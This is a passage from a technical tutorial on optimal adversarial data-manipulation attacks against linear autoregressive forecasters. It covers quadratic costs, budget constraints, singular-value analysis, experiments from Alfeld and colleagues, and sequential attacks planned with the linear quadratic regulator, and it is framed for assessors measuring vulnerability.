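$$S = \begin{pmatrix} I_{h-1} & 0 \\ 0^{\top}_{h-d-1} & \overleftarrow{\theta}^{\top} \end{pmatrix},$$

where $I_{h-1}$ is an identity matrix with $h-1$ rows and $\overleftarrow{\theta}$ lists the $d$ model weights, starting with the one for the oldest value. The matrix needs $h$ columns, but the bottom row has only $(h-d-1) + d = h-1$ entries. For the One Week model, with $h = 3$ and $d = 2$, that makes two entries where there should be three. The block of zeros should have length $h-d$.

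Correcting the length is not enough, because the column of zeros in the upper part is on the wrong side. With the identity matrix on the left, each value stays where it is and the latest one drops out of the window. The correct matrix is

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I_{h-1} \\ 0^{\top}_{h-d} & \overleftarrow{\theta}^{\top} \end{pmatrix}.$$

Correcting only the length gives One Week forecasts of $(0, 1, -0.8)$ instead of $(0.4, -1, -0.74)$. Alfeld and colleagues repeat both mistakes in the general matrix of their 2017 paper. But the forecasts in the 2016 example and the matrix $M$ in the 2017 example are correct, so the mistakes are probably in the typesetting, not the code. Computing one short forecast by hand and comparing it with $S^hZx$ is a quick way to check a new implementation.

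### Which targets are cheap

A linear predictor responds more strongly to some combinations of input changes than to others. The *singular value decomposition* quantifies this by splitting $M$ into pairs of directions, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Each pair has a *singular value* $s$, and a change of length 1 along the input direction moves the output by $s$ along the paired output direction. The input directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the output directions, so pushing the forecast along one output direction doesn't move it along the others.

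When $W$ and $H$ are both identity matrices, the attacker's problem therefore splits into separate single-output problems. In each direction, the attack closes a share

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

of the gap. This is the earlier $a/(1+a)$ with $a = s^2/\lambda$. Chung and colleagues call these shares filter factors (they write $\lambda^2$ for the weight on the penalty). Here are the directions for the One Week forecaster. The third has no input partner, since two inputs cannot steer three forecasts independently.

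| Change to (Monday, Tuesday) | Direction of the forecast shift | s | Share of gap closed at λ = 0.5 | Part of the initial loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.643, 0.766) | (0.836, −0.082, −0.543) | 0.919 | 63% | 0.0003 |
| (−0.766, −0.643) | (0.278, 0.915, 0.291) | 0.497 | 33% | 1.684 |
| none | (0.473, −0.394, 0.788) | 0 | 0% | 0.224 |

The easiest shift in the forecast raises Wednesday and lowers Friday. This fits the model's weight of −0.6 on the value from two days before, since a high Wednesday lowers the forecast for Friday. The harder shift raises all three days, Thursday most. Moving the forecast by one unit requires squared input changes totaling 1.18 in the first direction and 4.05 in the second.

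The 0.224 in the last row is the disappointment. Almost all of the gap to the running target lies in the high-effort direction. Suppose the attacker instead wanted $(1.48, -1.11, -1.44)$, which lies in the low-effort direction and is as far from the honest forecast as the closest achievable point to the running target is. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the best attack toward it would remove 86% of the loss at an effort of 0.393. For the running target, an effort of 0.373 removes only 55% of the removable loss. The distance to a target is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to hit, and an average over random targets can hide a few that take very little effort. An assessor can find those directly from the largest singular values.

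For other choices of $W$ and $H$, the same interpretation applies after a change of variables. If $W = V^{\top}V$ and $H = G^{\top}G$, with $G$ invertible, the relevant singular values are those of $VMG^{-1}$. Alfeld and colleagues used the same matrix in 2017 to find the strongest repulsive attack on a forecaster. If some changes take no effort, $G$ is not invertible, and Chung and colleagues describe the generalised singular values that then replace the ordinary ones.

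The decomposition also limits the attacker's effort. If the best attack closes a share $q$ of the gap in some direction, the remaining loss there is $(1-q)^2$ of the initial loss in that direction, and the effort is $q(1-q)$ of it. Since $q(1-q)$ is never more than a quarter, the total effort is at most a quarter of the initial loss for every linear predictor. In the One Week example, the initial loss of 1.908 limits the effort to 0.477. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the squared changes therefore cannot add up to more than 0.954, a limit an assessor could work out without knowing the model's weights.

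Effort in a given direction is highest when $s^2 = \lambda$. If the predictor is much more sensitive than that, a small change closes the gap. If it is much less sensitive, the attacker changes the input little because closing the gap would take too much effort. A large input change therefore does not imply that the predictor is sensitive.

### Loss against effort

An assessor who does not know the attacker's costs can solve the problem for a range of $\lambda$. For the running target the results are:

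| λ | Change to Monday | Change to Tuesday | Loss | Squared changes | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0 | 0 | 1.908 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | −0.049 | −0.039 | 1.827 | 0.004 | 0.040 |
| 2 | −0.224 | −0.180 | 1.558 | 0.082 | 0.165 |
| 1 | −0.402 | −0.325 | 1.307 | 0.267 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | −0.669 | −0.545 | 0.978 | 0.745 | 0.373 |
| 0.25 | −1.004 | −0.822 | 0.650 | 1.684 | 0.421 |
| 0.1 | −1.435 | −1.181 | 0.364 | 3.455 | 0.346 |
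| 0.01 | −1.936 | −1.598 | 0.226 | 6.301 | 0.063 |
| toward 0 | −2.014 | −1.664 | 0.224 | 6.822 | 0 |

As $\lambda$ falls, the loss goes down and the squared changes go up. *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) states this as a general result for Tikhonov regularisation. The effort in the last column, however, rises to 0.421 and then falls, because $\lambda$ eventually shrinks faster than the squared changes grow. A plot of the attacker's options should therefore show the loss against the squared changes, or against $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ if some inputs take more effort to change than others.

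That curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. Its slope at each point is $-\lambda$, because the attacker stops where further squared change would reduce the loss by $\lambda$ per unit. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to a cap on the squared changes, so an assessor who has a cap in mind but no cost can also use the curve.

The curve has this shape because of how loss changes as the full attack, the one that reaches the closest achievable forecast, is scaled down. Halving every change in it reduces the sum of squared changes to a quarter but still removes three quarters of the removable loss, for any linear predictor and target. In the One Week example, the full attack changes Monday's 1 to about −1, while the halved attack, which is very nearly the attack for $\lambda = 0.25$, changes it only to about 0. A defender therefore can't assume they are safe just because a full attack would require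 implausibly large changes.

### Very small and very large λ

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the loss approaches the disappointment, and the attack approaches the lowest-effort one that reaches the closest achievable forecast. When $\lambda$ is exactly zero, the best attack may not be unique. In the single-output example, every perturbation with $3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2 = 10$ hits the target, so all of them have the same loss. The formula then fails because the matrix $M^{\top}WM$ has no inverse. With a tiny positive $\lambda$, the formula gives very nearly $(1.2, 1.6)$, the smallest perturbation that hits the target.

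A small $\lambda$ can also cause numerical problems. Completely closing a gap in a direction with singular value $s$ takes a change $1/s$ times as large as the gap, so when $s$ is close to zero, a rounding error in the forecasts can become a large error in the attack. Alfeld and colleagues had a related problem in their experiments with random models, so they limited the condition number of their matrices (the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest) and removed the occasional unstable result. An assessor who does the same should report how many cases were removed, since they may include the models that respond most unevenly.

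At the other extreme, when $\lambda$ is very large, $M^{\top}WM$ hardly matters next to $\lambda H$ and the attack is approximately

$$\delta \approx \frac{1}{\lambda} H^{-1}M^{\top}W(t - Mx).$$

For the running target with $\lambda = 10$ this gives $(-0.050, -0.040)$, close to the exact $(-0.049, -0.039)$. The attack shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ but never reaches zero. A very small change to the inputs reduces the loss in proportion to its size, while its cost is proportional to the square of its size, so some change always lowers the sum of loss and cost unless $M^{\top}Wg$ is zero.

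It is doubtful that real attackers behave this way. A quadratic cost makes small changes almost free, but the paper mill might instead pay a flat price for each unit of change. Starting from the honest inputs, lowering Monday reduces the loss by about 1.01 per unit and lowering Tuesday by about 0.80, so at any price above 1.01 per unit the mill does best to leave both days alone. A fixed cost, such as the risk of a fine for any false report, can also deter the attack. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the attacker gains 0.557 in total, so an expected fine worth 0.6 would be enough. The quadratic formula would still predict changes of −0.669 and −0.545, because a fixed cost does not affect its gradient. Before relying on the formula for an attacker with high costs, an assessor should therefore compare the net gain with any fixed cost.

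## The exact attack on a linear predictor under a fixed budget

An attacker with a botnet of fixed size or a fixed stock of gas does not trade each change off against a price. They can do anything up to a limit and nothing beyond it. With a linear predictor and squared loss, this attacker minimises

$$J(\delta) = (M\delta - g)^{\top} W (M\delta - g) \quad \text{over all } \delta \in A,$$

where $g = t - Mx$ is the gap to the target and $A$ is the feasible set. There is usually no single formula for the answer, because it depends on which limits the attacker runs into. For most of the limits in common use, though, standard software can compute the best attack.

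### Convexity and quadratic programs

A set is *convex* if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The perturbations that change each input by at most 0.5 form a convex set, since any weighted average of two permitted perturbations is also permitted. A function is convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line joining them. The squared loss of a linear predictor is convex in $\delta$ because the errors are linear in $\delta$ and the square of a linear function never curves downward.

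When both the loss and the feasible set are convex, an attack that no small adjustment can improve is the best attack overall. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove this by contradiction in *Convex Optimization*. Suppose an attack is the best in its neighbourhood, but a better one exists elsewhere in the feasible set. Every point on the line between the two is feasible because the set is convex, and the loss is lower a short way along that line because the loss is convex. That nearby point is in the neighbourhood, so the first attack was not the best there. A solver can therefore find the best attack by reducing the loss until no small step reduces it further. This guarantee does not apply to a repulsive attacker, who maximises a convex function.

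If the limits are linear inequalities, the attacker's problem is a *quadratic program*, which solvers expect in the form

$$\min_{\delta} \; \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}P\,\delta + q^{\top}\delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\delta \le b,$$

with $P = 2M^{\top}WM$ and $q = -2M^{\top}Wg$. Alfeld and colleagues use half of each. Without an effort term this is harmless, but it does change the value that the solver returns. With $P$ and $q$ as above, the assessor gets the attacker's loss by adding the initial loss to that value. With the halved version, they have to double the value first.

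### Writing the limits as inequalities

In the form $C\delta \le b$, the limits of the botnet's owner (at most $\beta$ added each day) and the commodity holder (at most $\beta$ added in total) are

$$\begin{pmatrix} I \\ -I \end{pmatrix}\delta \le \begin{pmatrix} \beta\mathbf{1} \\ \mathbf{0} \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{1}^{\top} \\ -I \end{pmatrix}\delta \le \begin{pmatrix} \beta \\ \mathbf{0} \end{pmatrix},$$

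where $\mathbf{1}$ and $\mathbf{0}$ are columns of ones and zeros. The rows with $-I$ state that no change may be negative. If the attacker can also lower values by up to $\beta$ a day, the zeros in the first system become $\beta$.

A total budget for changes in both directions, $\sum_i |\delta_i| \le \beta$, takes slightly more work because an absolute value is not linear. One could write an inequality for every combination of signs, but with ten inputs that makes 1,024 of them. It is better to add a helper variable $u_i$ for each input and require

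$$-u_i \le \delta_i \le u_i, \qquad \sum_i u_i \le \beta,$$

which takes 21 inequalities for ten inputs.

Many other limits fit the same form. An input that the forecaster verifies gets a cap of zero. If a reported stock cannot be negative, then $x_i + \delta_i \ge 0$. If a shop can only move sales from one day to another, then $\sum_i \delta_i = 0$, which can be written as two inequalities. An automatic check on jumps between consecutive days is also linear. An assessor can combine these limits, as long as they track whether each one applies to the change $\delta_i$ or to the reported value $x_i + \delta_i$.

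### One Week with a cap on each day

Take the running target $t = (1, 0, 0)$, with equal weights, and let the attacker change each day's value by at most 0.5 in either direction. Written out, the loss is

$$J = 0.4941\,\delta_{\text{Mon}}^2 + 0.5981\,\delta_{\text{Tue}}^2 - 0.5895\,\delta_{\text{Mon}}\delta_{\text{Tue}} + 1.0092\,\delta_{\text{Mon}} + 0.8030\,\delta_{\text{Tue}} + 1.9076.$$

The best attack is $(-0.5, -0.5)$. It changes the forecast to $(0.45, -0.675, -0.6075)$ and reduces the loss from 1.908 to 1.127. This reduction is 46% of what an unlimited attacker could achieve.

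To verify this, compute the gradient of the loss at $(-0.5, -0.5)$:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \delta_{\text{Mon}}} = 0.810, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \delta_{\text{Tue}}} = 0.500.$$

Both are positive, and the attacker cannot lower either value further without exceeding the caps. Every permitted move therefore raises at least one value, which increases the loss. Because the problem is convex, no distant attack can be better either.

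The general version of this check is a set of *optimality conditions*, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions. Each inequality gets a multiplier $\mu_i \ge 0$, which must be zero unless the attack is right at that limit, and the multipliers must balance the gradient:

$$\nabla J(\delta) + C^{\top}\mu = 0.$$

Here the multipliers are 0.810 and 0.500 for the two lower limits and zero for the upper limits. Because the problem is convex, any attack that satisfies the conditions is optimal, so an assessor can check a reported attack with a few matrix multiplications, without running a solver.

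The multipliers also show how much each limit matters. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that tightening a limit raises the minimum by at least the multiplier times the amount of tightening. If the forecaster reduces Monday's cap from 0.5 to 0.4, the attacker's loss rises by 0.086, compared with the multiplier's lower bound of 0.081. The same reduction for Tuesday raises the loss by 0.056, compared with a lower bound of 0.050. Monday is therefore the better day to restrict for this target.

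Cutting each change in the unlimited attack down to its cap does not always give the best attack, so it cannot replace the solver. It works in the example above, where $(-2.01, -1.66)$ becomes $(-0.5, -0.5)$. But if Monday's cap is 0.1 and Tuesday's is 2, it gives $(-0.1, -1.66)$ and a loss of 2.03, which is worse for the attacker than leaving the data alone. The large change to Tuesday helps the attacker only when combined with a large change to Monday. The optimum is $(-0.1, -0.72)$, with a loss of 1.50.

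### One Week with a total budget

If the attacker can instead divide a total absolute change of 1 between the two days in any way, the attack $(-0.5, -0.5)$ is still available, but the best one is about $(-0.592, -0.408)$, with a loss of 1.113. Both components of the gradient are then 0.664. Whenever an attacker with a total budget changes several inputs, the gradient components for those inputs must be equal in size at the best attack. Otherwise, if a small change reduced the loss more on Monday than on Tuesday, the attacker would move some of the budget to Monday.

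With a very small budget, the attacker changes only Monday, because at the unaltered inputs lowering Monday reduces the loss by 1.01 per unit, compared with 0.80 for Tuesday. The two rates become equal only once Monday has been lowered by 0.131. A total budget tends to concentrate the attack on a few inputs, while a cap on each input tends to spread it out.

The gradient at the honest inputs also shows why the botnet's owner and the commodity holder, who can only increase values, cannot move the forecast closer to this target. Both components are positive, so increasing either value raises the loss at first, and because the loss is convex, no larger combination of increases can bring it below its starting value. This result applies only to this target. For the mirror-image target, on the opposite side of the honest forecast, these attackers could achieve by raising values exactly what the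 running example's attacker achieves by lowering them.

Convexity also limits how much a forecaster gains by tightening a budget. If the caps are halved, the attacker can still make half of each change in the old attack, which removes at least half as much loss. In the example with a cap on each day, the attack removes 0.780 under a cap of 0.5 and 0.422 under a cap of 0.25.

### Absolute error and largest error

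An attacker who minimises the sum of absolute errors, or the largest error, has a convex problem too. With linear limits it is a *linear program*, in which both the objective and the limits are linear. For the sum, the attacker adds a variable $r_i$ for each forecast and solves

$$\min_{\delta,\,r} \; \sum_i r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad -r \le M\delta - g \le r, \quad C\delta \le b.$$

For the largest error, a single variable replaces all the $r_i$. Boyd and Vandenberghe give both reformulations for general fitting problems. They also describe CVXPY, a Python package that builds these matrices from a problem written in roughly its mathematical form, so few assessors will need to build them by hand.

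With a cap of 0.5 on each day, all three kinds of attacker choose $(-0.5, -0.5)$. With a total budget of 1, they choose differently:

| The attacker minimises | Change to (Monday, Tuesday) | Forecast | Squared loss | Sum of errors | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | (−0.592, −0.408) | (0.551, −0.680, −0.671) | 1.113 | 1.799 | 0.680 |
| Sum of absolute errors | (−1, 0) | (1, −0.7, −0.95) | 1.393 | 1.650 | 0.950 |
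| Largest error | (−0.391, −0.609) | (0.330, −0.670, −0.533) | 1.181 | 1.872 | 0.670 |

The attacker who minimises the sum of the absolute errors uses the whole budget on Monday. They hit Wednesday's target exactly and let Friday's forecast get worse, because a single error of 0.95 adds as much to the sum as several smaller errors with the same total. The attacker who minimises the largest error starts by reducing Thursday's, where the unattacked forecast is furthest from its target, and accepts a worse forecast for Wednesday. The choice of loss can therefore determine which input the attacker falsifies most, so an assessor who is unsure of the loss should run the attack with all three. Each run takes a fraction of a second for a model of this size.

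### A cap on Euclidean length

Alfeld and colleagues left one natural limit for later work, a cap on the sum of squared changes:

$$\delta^{\top}\delta \le \rho^2.$$

This inequality is quadratic, so the problem is no longer a quadratic program in the sense above. It is still easy, because the solution comes from the closed form for quadratic costs. The assessor first checks whether the smallest attack that reaches the closest achievable forecast fits within the cap. If it does, it is optimal. If not, the best attack is

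$$\delta(\lambda) = (M^{\top}WM + \lambda I)^{-1}M^{\top}Wg$$

for the one positive $\lambda$ at which its length is exactly $\rho$. *Analysis of Krylov Subspace Solutions of Regularized Nonconvex Quadratic Problems* (2018) gives the conditions behind this for a more general problem, in which the function may also curve downward, and notes that the multiplier $\lambda$ always exists and is unique.

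The length of $\delta(\lambda)$ falls steadily as $\lambda$ grows, so the assessor can find $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving an interval. In the One Week example with $\rho^2 = 0.5$, the earlier results for quadratic costs give a squared length of 0.745 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.267 at $\lambda = 1$, so $\lambda$ lies between 0.5 and 1. Trying $\lambda = 0.75$ gives 0.418, which is too small, and $\lambda = 0.625$ gives 0.547, which is too large. The search converges on $\lambda = 0.665$, where $\delta = (-0.549, -0.446)$ and the loss is 1.119.

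This loss falls between the results for the two earlier budgets because the feasible sets are nested. The attacks that change each input by at most 0.5 form a square. The square fits inside the circle of radius $\sqrt{0.5}$, which fits inside the diamond of attacks with a total absolute change of at most 1.

The equation for $\lambda$ is called the *secular equation* in numerical optimisation. *An active-set algorithm for norm constrained quadratic problems* (2019) replaces the search for $\lambda$ with a single eigenvalue computation, which helps when the problem is not convex, because the secular equation can then have several roots. For an attractive attack on a linear predictor, repeatedly halving the interval that contains $\lambda$ is enough. If some inputs take more effort to change than others, $H$ replaces $I$. If there is also a cap on each day's change, one multiplier is no longer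 enough, but the problem stays convex and a general solver can handle it.

### When only one output matters

An attacker who cares about a single output does not need a solver for any of these three budgets. Let $w$ be the row of $M$ for that output. The furthest the attacker can move it is:

- $\beta \sum_i |w_i|$ with a cap of $\beta$ on each change
- $\beta \max_i |w_i|$ with a cap of $\beta$ on the total absolute change
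- $\rho\,|w|$ with a cap of $\rho$ on the Euclidean length

The quantity that multiplies the budget is the *dual norm* of $w$. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) uses it to derive the perturbation that maximises a linear regression's error under any norm cap. An attractive attacker uses the same perturbation if the budget is too small to reach the target, and a scaled-down version otherwise.

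Wednesday's row is $(-0.6, 0.5)$, and the gap to a forecast of 1 is 0.6. A cap of 0.5 on each day allows the attacker to move the forecast by 0.55, just short of the target. A total budget of 1 allows a move of 0.6, which reaches it. Under the per-day cap, the attacker raises Tuesday's value, whereas for the three-day target they lowered it.

### A cap on the number of altered inputs

Some attackers can change a few inputs by a lot but cannot change the rest, for example because they control only some of the data suppliers. If they can choose which $k$ inputs to alter, the feasible set is not convex. For $k = 1$, an attacker may change Monday's input or Tuesday's, but the average of those two attacks changes both inputs and so is not permitted.

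For a short AR model, the assessor can solve the problem separately for every choice of $k$ inputs and keep the best result. In the One Week example with $k = 1$ and no limit on the size of the change, the best change to Monday is −1.02, which leaves a loss of 1.392, and the best change to Tuesday is −0.67, which leaves a loss of 1.638. So an attacker who can change only one day, but by any amount, does worse than one who can shift both days by half a unit.

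Checking every choice soon becomes impractical. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 inputs out of 30, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 out of 100. Statisticians face the same problem in best subset selection, where they choose the $k$ variables that best explain an outcome. *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017) notes that the problem is NP-hard and that statisticians long considered it unsolvable beyond about 30 variables, a view shaped by the software they had.

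The usual shortcut, called the Lasso in regression, is to cap the sum of absolute changes instead of their number, which makes the problem convex again. *COMBSS* (2022), which proposes an alternative, reports that the Lasso is much faster than an exact search but typically does not find the best subset. *On the Exact Solution to a Smart Grid Cyber-Security Analysis Problem* (Sou, Sandberg and Johansson, 2012) gives an exception. It studies false data attacks on the measurements that a power grid's operator uses to estimate the state of the network, and proves that the absolute-value version of its problem finds an attack that alters the fewest measurements. The proof covers only that problem, so the shortcut may not find the attack with the fewest changes for a forecaster's $M$.

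Even when the shortcut leads to the wrong inputs, it can give a useful bound. Suppose the attacker can alter at most $k$ inputs, each by at most $\beta$. The absolute changes then sum to at most $k\beta$, so every permitted attack also satisfies the looser convex limits, and the attacker cannot do better than the convex optimum. In the One Week example with $k = 1$ and $\beta = 1$, the convex optimum is $(-0.592, -0.408)$ with a loss of 1.113, while the true optimum is $(-1, 0)$ with a loss of 1.393. Keeping only the input with the larger change and solving again for that input finds the true optimum here, but may fail elsewhere. If the resulting attack's loss is close to the bound, the assessor knows the attack is nearly optimal without checking every subset. The bound requires a cap on both the size of each change and the number of changes, as Zhang and colleagues impose.

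### Tests on random models

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two simpler strategies. *Random* draws 100 attacks and keeps the best. *Greedy* works backward from the latest input, making the best change to each value and keeping it while choosing the next. They chose this order because the latest value enters more of the forecast formulas directly. In the One Week example, Tuesday enters the formulas for both Wednesday and Thursday, while Monday enters only Wednesday's.

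In the first experiment they drew four AR models of order 5 at random, rejecting any that were not stationary, that is, any whose series would change in average or spread over time. The forecaster predicted seven days ahead, with all days weighted equally, and the attacker could change each of the five inputs by at most 1/3 in either direction. For each model they drew 1,000 targets, drawing each entry independently from a standard normal distribution. They measured how far the loss after each attack exceeded the disappointment.

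The optimal attack always did best, as it has to, but its advantage varied a lot between models. Random tended to do better than Greedy on the first model and worse on the second, and neither was clearly better on the other two. Alfeld and colleagues concluded that it was unclear from these four models whether the optimal attack brought significant gains.

So Alfeld and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,000 random models and one attack on each. Both simple strategies did significantly worse than the optimal attack, and Greedy did slightly better than Random on the mean and the median. The first experiment had four times as many attacks but only four models, and since the advantage depends mainly on the model, the second is better evidence. Anyone comparing methods of attack on synthetic data should therefore add more models before adding more targets. To avoid a long tail, the second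 experiment considered only the lowest 95% of losses. This leaves out the attacker's worst failures, so the averages probably make all three strategies look better than they are.

It isn't surprising that 100 random draws fall short, even with five inputs, because the best attack tends to push several inputs to their limits at once when the caps bind. The paper does not specify how Random draws its changes. If it draws them uniformly over the permitted range, the chance that all five go in the right direction and use at least half of the cap is 1 in 1,024. A hundred draws would include such an attack about 9% of the time.

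These experiments show how the strategies compare, but because the targets are random, they are a weaker guide to how vulnerable real forecasters are. Alfeld and colleagues also left open how the attacker's success depends on the model's order, the forecast horizon and the type of budget.

### Natural gas prices

In the same paper, Alfeld and colleagues also tested the attack on US natural gas prices for 2014. They subtracted the average, fitted an AR model of order 5 and used it to forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted the forecast to spike 0.15 above the average on the fifth and tenth days and equal the average on the others. A second attacker wanted dips of the same size on the same days. Each could only raise past prices, by a total of at most 0.1.

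The first attacker produced both spikes and nearly matched the closest achievable forecast. The second did well on the tenth day but produced less of the dip on the fifth. The closest achievable forecast contained that dip, so Alfeld and colleagues attribute the failure to the attacker's limits rather than to the model.

This is plausible, since an attacker who wants lower forecasts but can only raise past prices has to rely on inputs with a negative effect. If both attackers could change prices in either direction and the honest forecast were zero on every day, their results would be mirror images. The difference must therefore come from the ban on lowering prices, the shape of the honest forecast, or both, and one test on one forecast does not show which.

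The misprinted weight matrix makes the missed dip harder to interpret, because it gives full weight to the first day and a tenth of that to the fifth. If Alfeld and colleagues ran the experiment with the printed matrix, missing the whole dip on the fifth day would have added only 0.00225 to the loss instead of 0.0225, and keeping the first day's forecast near zero would have drawn on the same small budget. The second attacker may then have missed the dip partly because it had so little weight in the loss. If the mistake is only in the printed text, the original explanation still holds. Rerunning the experiment with full weight on the fifth and tenth days would settle the question.

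The spikes may also not be entirely due to the attack. With a total budget of 0.1, the attacker can move a day's forecast by at most 0.1 times the largest entry in that day's row of $M$. Unless that entry is at least 1.5, a spike of 0.15 must be partly present in the forecast without the attack. Alfeld and colleagues do not print the fitted weights, so it is hard to tell how much of each spike the attack produced. Reporting the loss before and after the attack would have made this clear.

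### Varying the budget

In the last experiment, Alfeld and colleagues kept the natural gas prices but used 1,000 different targets. They replaced the attacker's total budget with a cap on each day's change, which they varied between 0 and 0.5, so that they could include Greedy. They also let the attacker lower prices as well as raise them. They wanted to measure how much a tighter limit would help a forecaster, who could impose one by inspecting data more carefully or punishing false reports more harshly.

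With loose caps, Greedy's median loss was slightly worse than the optimal attack's. As the caps tightened, both Greedy and Random came closer to the optimum. With a cap of zero, all three attacks are the same because no changes are allowed. Alfeld and colleagues suggest that loose caps give Greedy more room to make early choices that later changes cannot repair.

The One Week example fits this explanation. Here are the losses for the running target:

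| Cap on each day | Optimal attack | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.908 | 1.908 |
| 0.25 | 1.486 | 1.486 |
| 0.5 | 1.127 | 1.127 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.727 |
| 1.5 | 0.316 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.639 |

Greedy starts with Tuesday and lowers it by at most 0.67, because a larger change would increase the loss while Monday stays the same. For caps up to 0.67, Greedy matches the optimal attack, which also lowers both days by the full cap. With larger caps, the optimal attack lowers Tuesday further, but Greedy does not, even though it then changes Monday by as much as 1.42. At a cap of 2, a second pass would reduce Greedy's loss from 0.639 to 0.260, and further passes would converge on the optimum. This works because each day has its own cap. With a total budget, the first input could use all of it, and further passes that change one input at a time could not shift any of it to a better input.

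Tight limits reduce what any attacker can do, but within them a crude strategy does nearly as well as the exact solution. They therefore give a forecaster no extra protection against unsophisticated attackers.

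## Attacks that must be chosen before all the inputs are known

The attacks described so far assume that the attacker sees every past value before changing any of them, but some attackers have to act while the data arrive. A botnet's owner has to decide on Monday how many fake visits to create that day, before knowing how many real visitors will come on Tuesday. Alfeld and colleagues left this sequential case to future work.

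### How much hindsight is worth

A sequential attacker can do no better than one with hindsight, who could always choose the same perturbation. This holds for every possible series, and therefore on average, if both attackers have the same target, costs and limits.

The One Week example shows how loose this bound is. Take the running target $(1, 0, 0)$ with $\lambda = 0.5$. On Monday the attacker sees Monday's value, 1, and knows only that Tuesday's will be either 1 or 3, with equal probability. With hindsight, the best change to Monday is −0.816 if Tuesday turns out to be 1 and −0.523 if it turns out to be 3. The sequential attacker does best with the average of the two, −0.669, and then chooses the change to Tuesday after seeing Tuesday's value. On average, the attack reduces the sum of loss and effort by 0.902 with hindsight and by 0.882 without it. The exact attack therefore overstates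 this sequential attacker's gain by only about 2%. (Averaging works because all the costs are quadratic. With a cap on each change, the best choice for Monday need not be the average.)

Some attackers gain nothing from knowing all the inputs before they choose an attack. An attacker with no limits reports −1.01 for Monday and 0.34 for Tuesday, whatever the true values are. A repulsive attacker on a linear predictor doesn't need to know the inputs either if the limits don't depend on the data, because the perturbation shifts the forecast by $M\delta$ for any input. The same is true of an attractive attacker who wants to raise the forecast by 0.2.

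A perturbation prepared in advance can work even against a nonlinear predictor, where its effect depends on the inputs. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020) reports a single perturbation that fooled three trading algorithms on later, unseen market data. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) reports similar results, including for targeted attacks.

An attacker who prepares everything in advance makes no use of the data as they arrive. But an attacker who waits to see more of the data has fewer values left to change, as Gong, Li and colleagues (2019) describe in *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks*. They compute attacks on many recorded examples, using the full recording each time, then train a neural network to predict the next part of such an attack from the data seen so far. Their stated aim is to make a classifier give any wrong answer, so the attack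 is not attractive, but the same method could train the network on attractive attacks.

### Changing the environment instead of the record

Someone who misreports a gas price changes what the forecaster sees. Someone who buys gas changes the price itself, and tomorrow's price then starts from the new level. Chen and Zhu (2019), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, study this second kind of attacker. On day $i$ the attacker takes an action $u_i$, which enters the process that generates the series:

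$$x_{i+1} = f(x_i, x_{i-1}, \dots,\; u_i + \varepsilon_i).$$

Here $f$ is the environment's dynamics, not the predictor, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with mean zero. The forecaster had to estimate its fixed AR model, so the model may differ from the true dynamics.

Because this attacker changes the environment itself, every value the forecaster receives is correct, and checking reports against reality will not reveal the attack. The earlier bound does not apply if an assessor computes it for falsified records with the same daily cap. For example, if half of each day's value carries over to the next, an action of −0.5 every day eventually lowers the series by 1, twice the cap. The right bound is the one computed for an attacker who also acts on the environment but knows all the future noise.

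Chen and Zhu's attacker cares about forecasts made on many days. Let $y_{j|i}$ be the forecast made on day $i$ for day $j$, let $t_{j|i}$ be the attacker's target for it and let $w_{j|i}$ be its weight. The attacker minimises the expected value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} w_{j|i}\,(y_{j|i} - t_{j|i})^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} u_i^2,$$

where $T$ is the last day that any forecast concerns. The weights express what the attacker is after. If $w_{j|i}$ is 1 only for $j = i+1$, the attacker cares about every next-day forecast. If it is 1 only for $j = T$, they care about every forecast of the final day, which would suit a trader whose contract settles then. The last action, $u_{T-1}$, is always zero in the best attack, because it comes too late to influence any forecast that counts.

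Because of the noise, the attacker needs a policy rather than a fixed list of actions. A policy is a rule that gives each day's action based on the values seen so far.

### Planning by working backward

If the environment is linear, the attacker can compute the best policy exactly with the *linear quadratic regulator*, a standard method from control theory. The method starts with the last action that matters and works backward.

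Suppose the environment follows $x_{i+1} = 1 + 0.5x_i + u_i$ without noise and starts at $x_0 = 0$. The forecaster predicts the next day's value as $0.9 + 0.6x_i$. The attacker wants the forecasts made on days 1 and 2 to equal 1, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

Start with the second action. Once the attacker knows $x_1$, the second forecast misses the target by

$$0.9 + 0.6(1 + 0.5x_1 + u_1) - 1 = 0.5 + 0.3x_1 + 0.6u_1.$$

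Minimising the square of this plus $0.1u_1^2$ gives $u_1 = -1.304\,(0.5 + 0.3x_1)$. With that action, the second forecast's loss and the effort total $0.217\,(0.5 + 0.3x_1)^2$. The attacker therefore knows what this later total will be for any value of $x_1$.

Now take the first action. Since $x_1 = 1 + u_0$, the first forecast misses by $0.5 + 0.6u_0$, and the total cost is

$$(0.5 + 0.6u_0)^2 + 0.1u_0^2 + 0.217\,(0.8 + 0.3u_0)^2.$$

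The minimum is at $u_0 = -0.734$. A *greedy* attacker, who considers only the next forecast and the effort of influencing it, leaves out the last term and chooses −0.652. The planning attacker acts more strongly because half of $x_1$ carries over to the next day, when the forecaster multiplies it by 0.6. Lowering $x_1$ by 1 therefore also lowers the second forecast by 0.3 without further effort.

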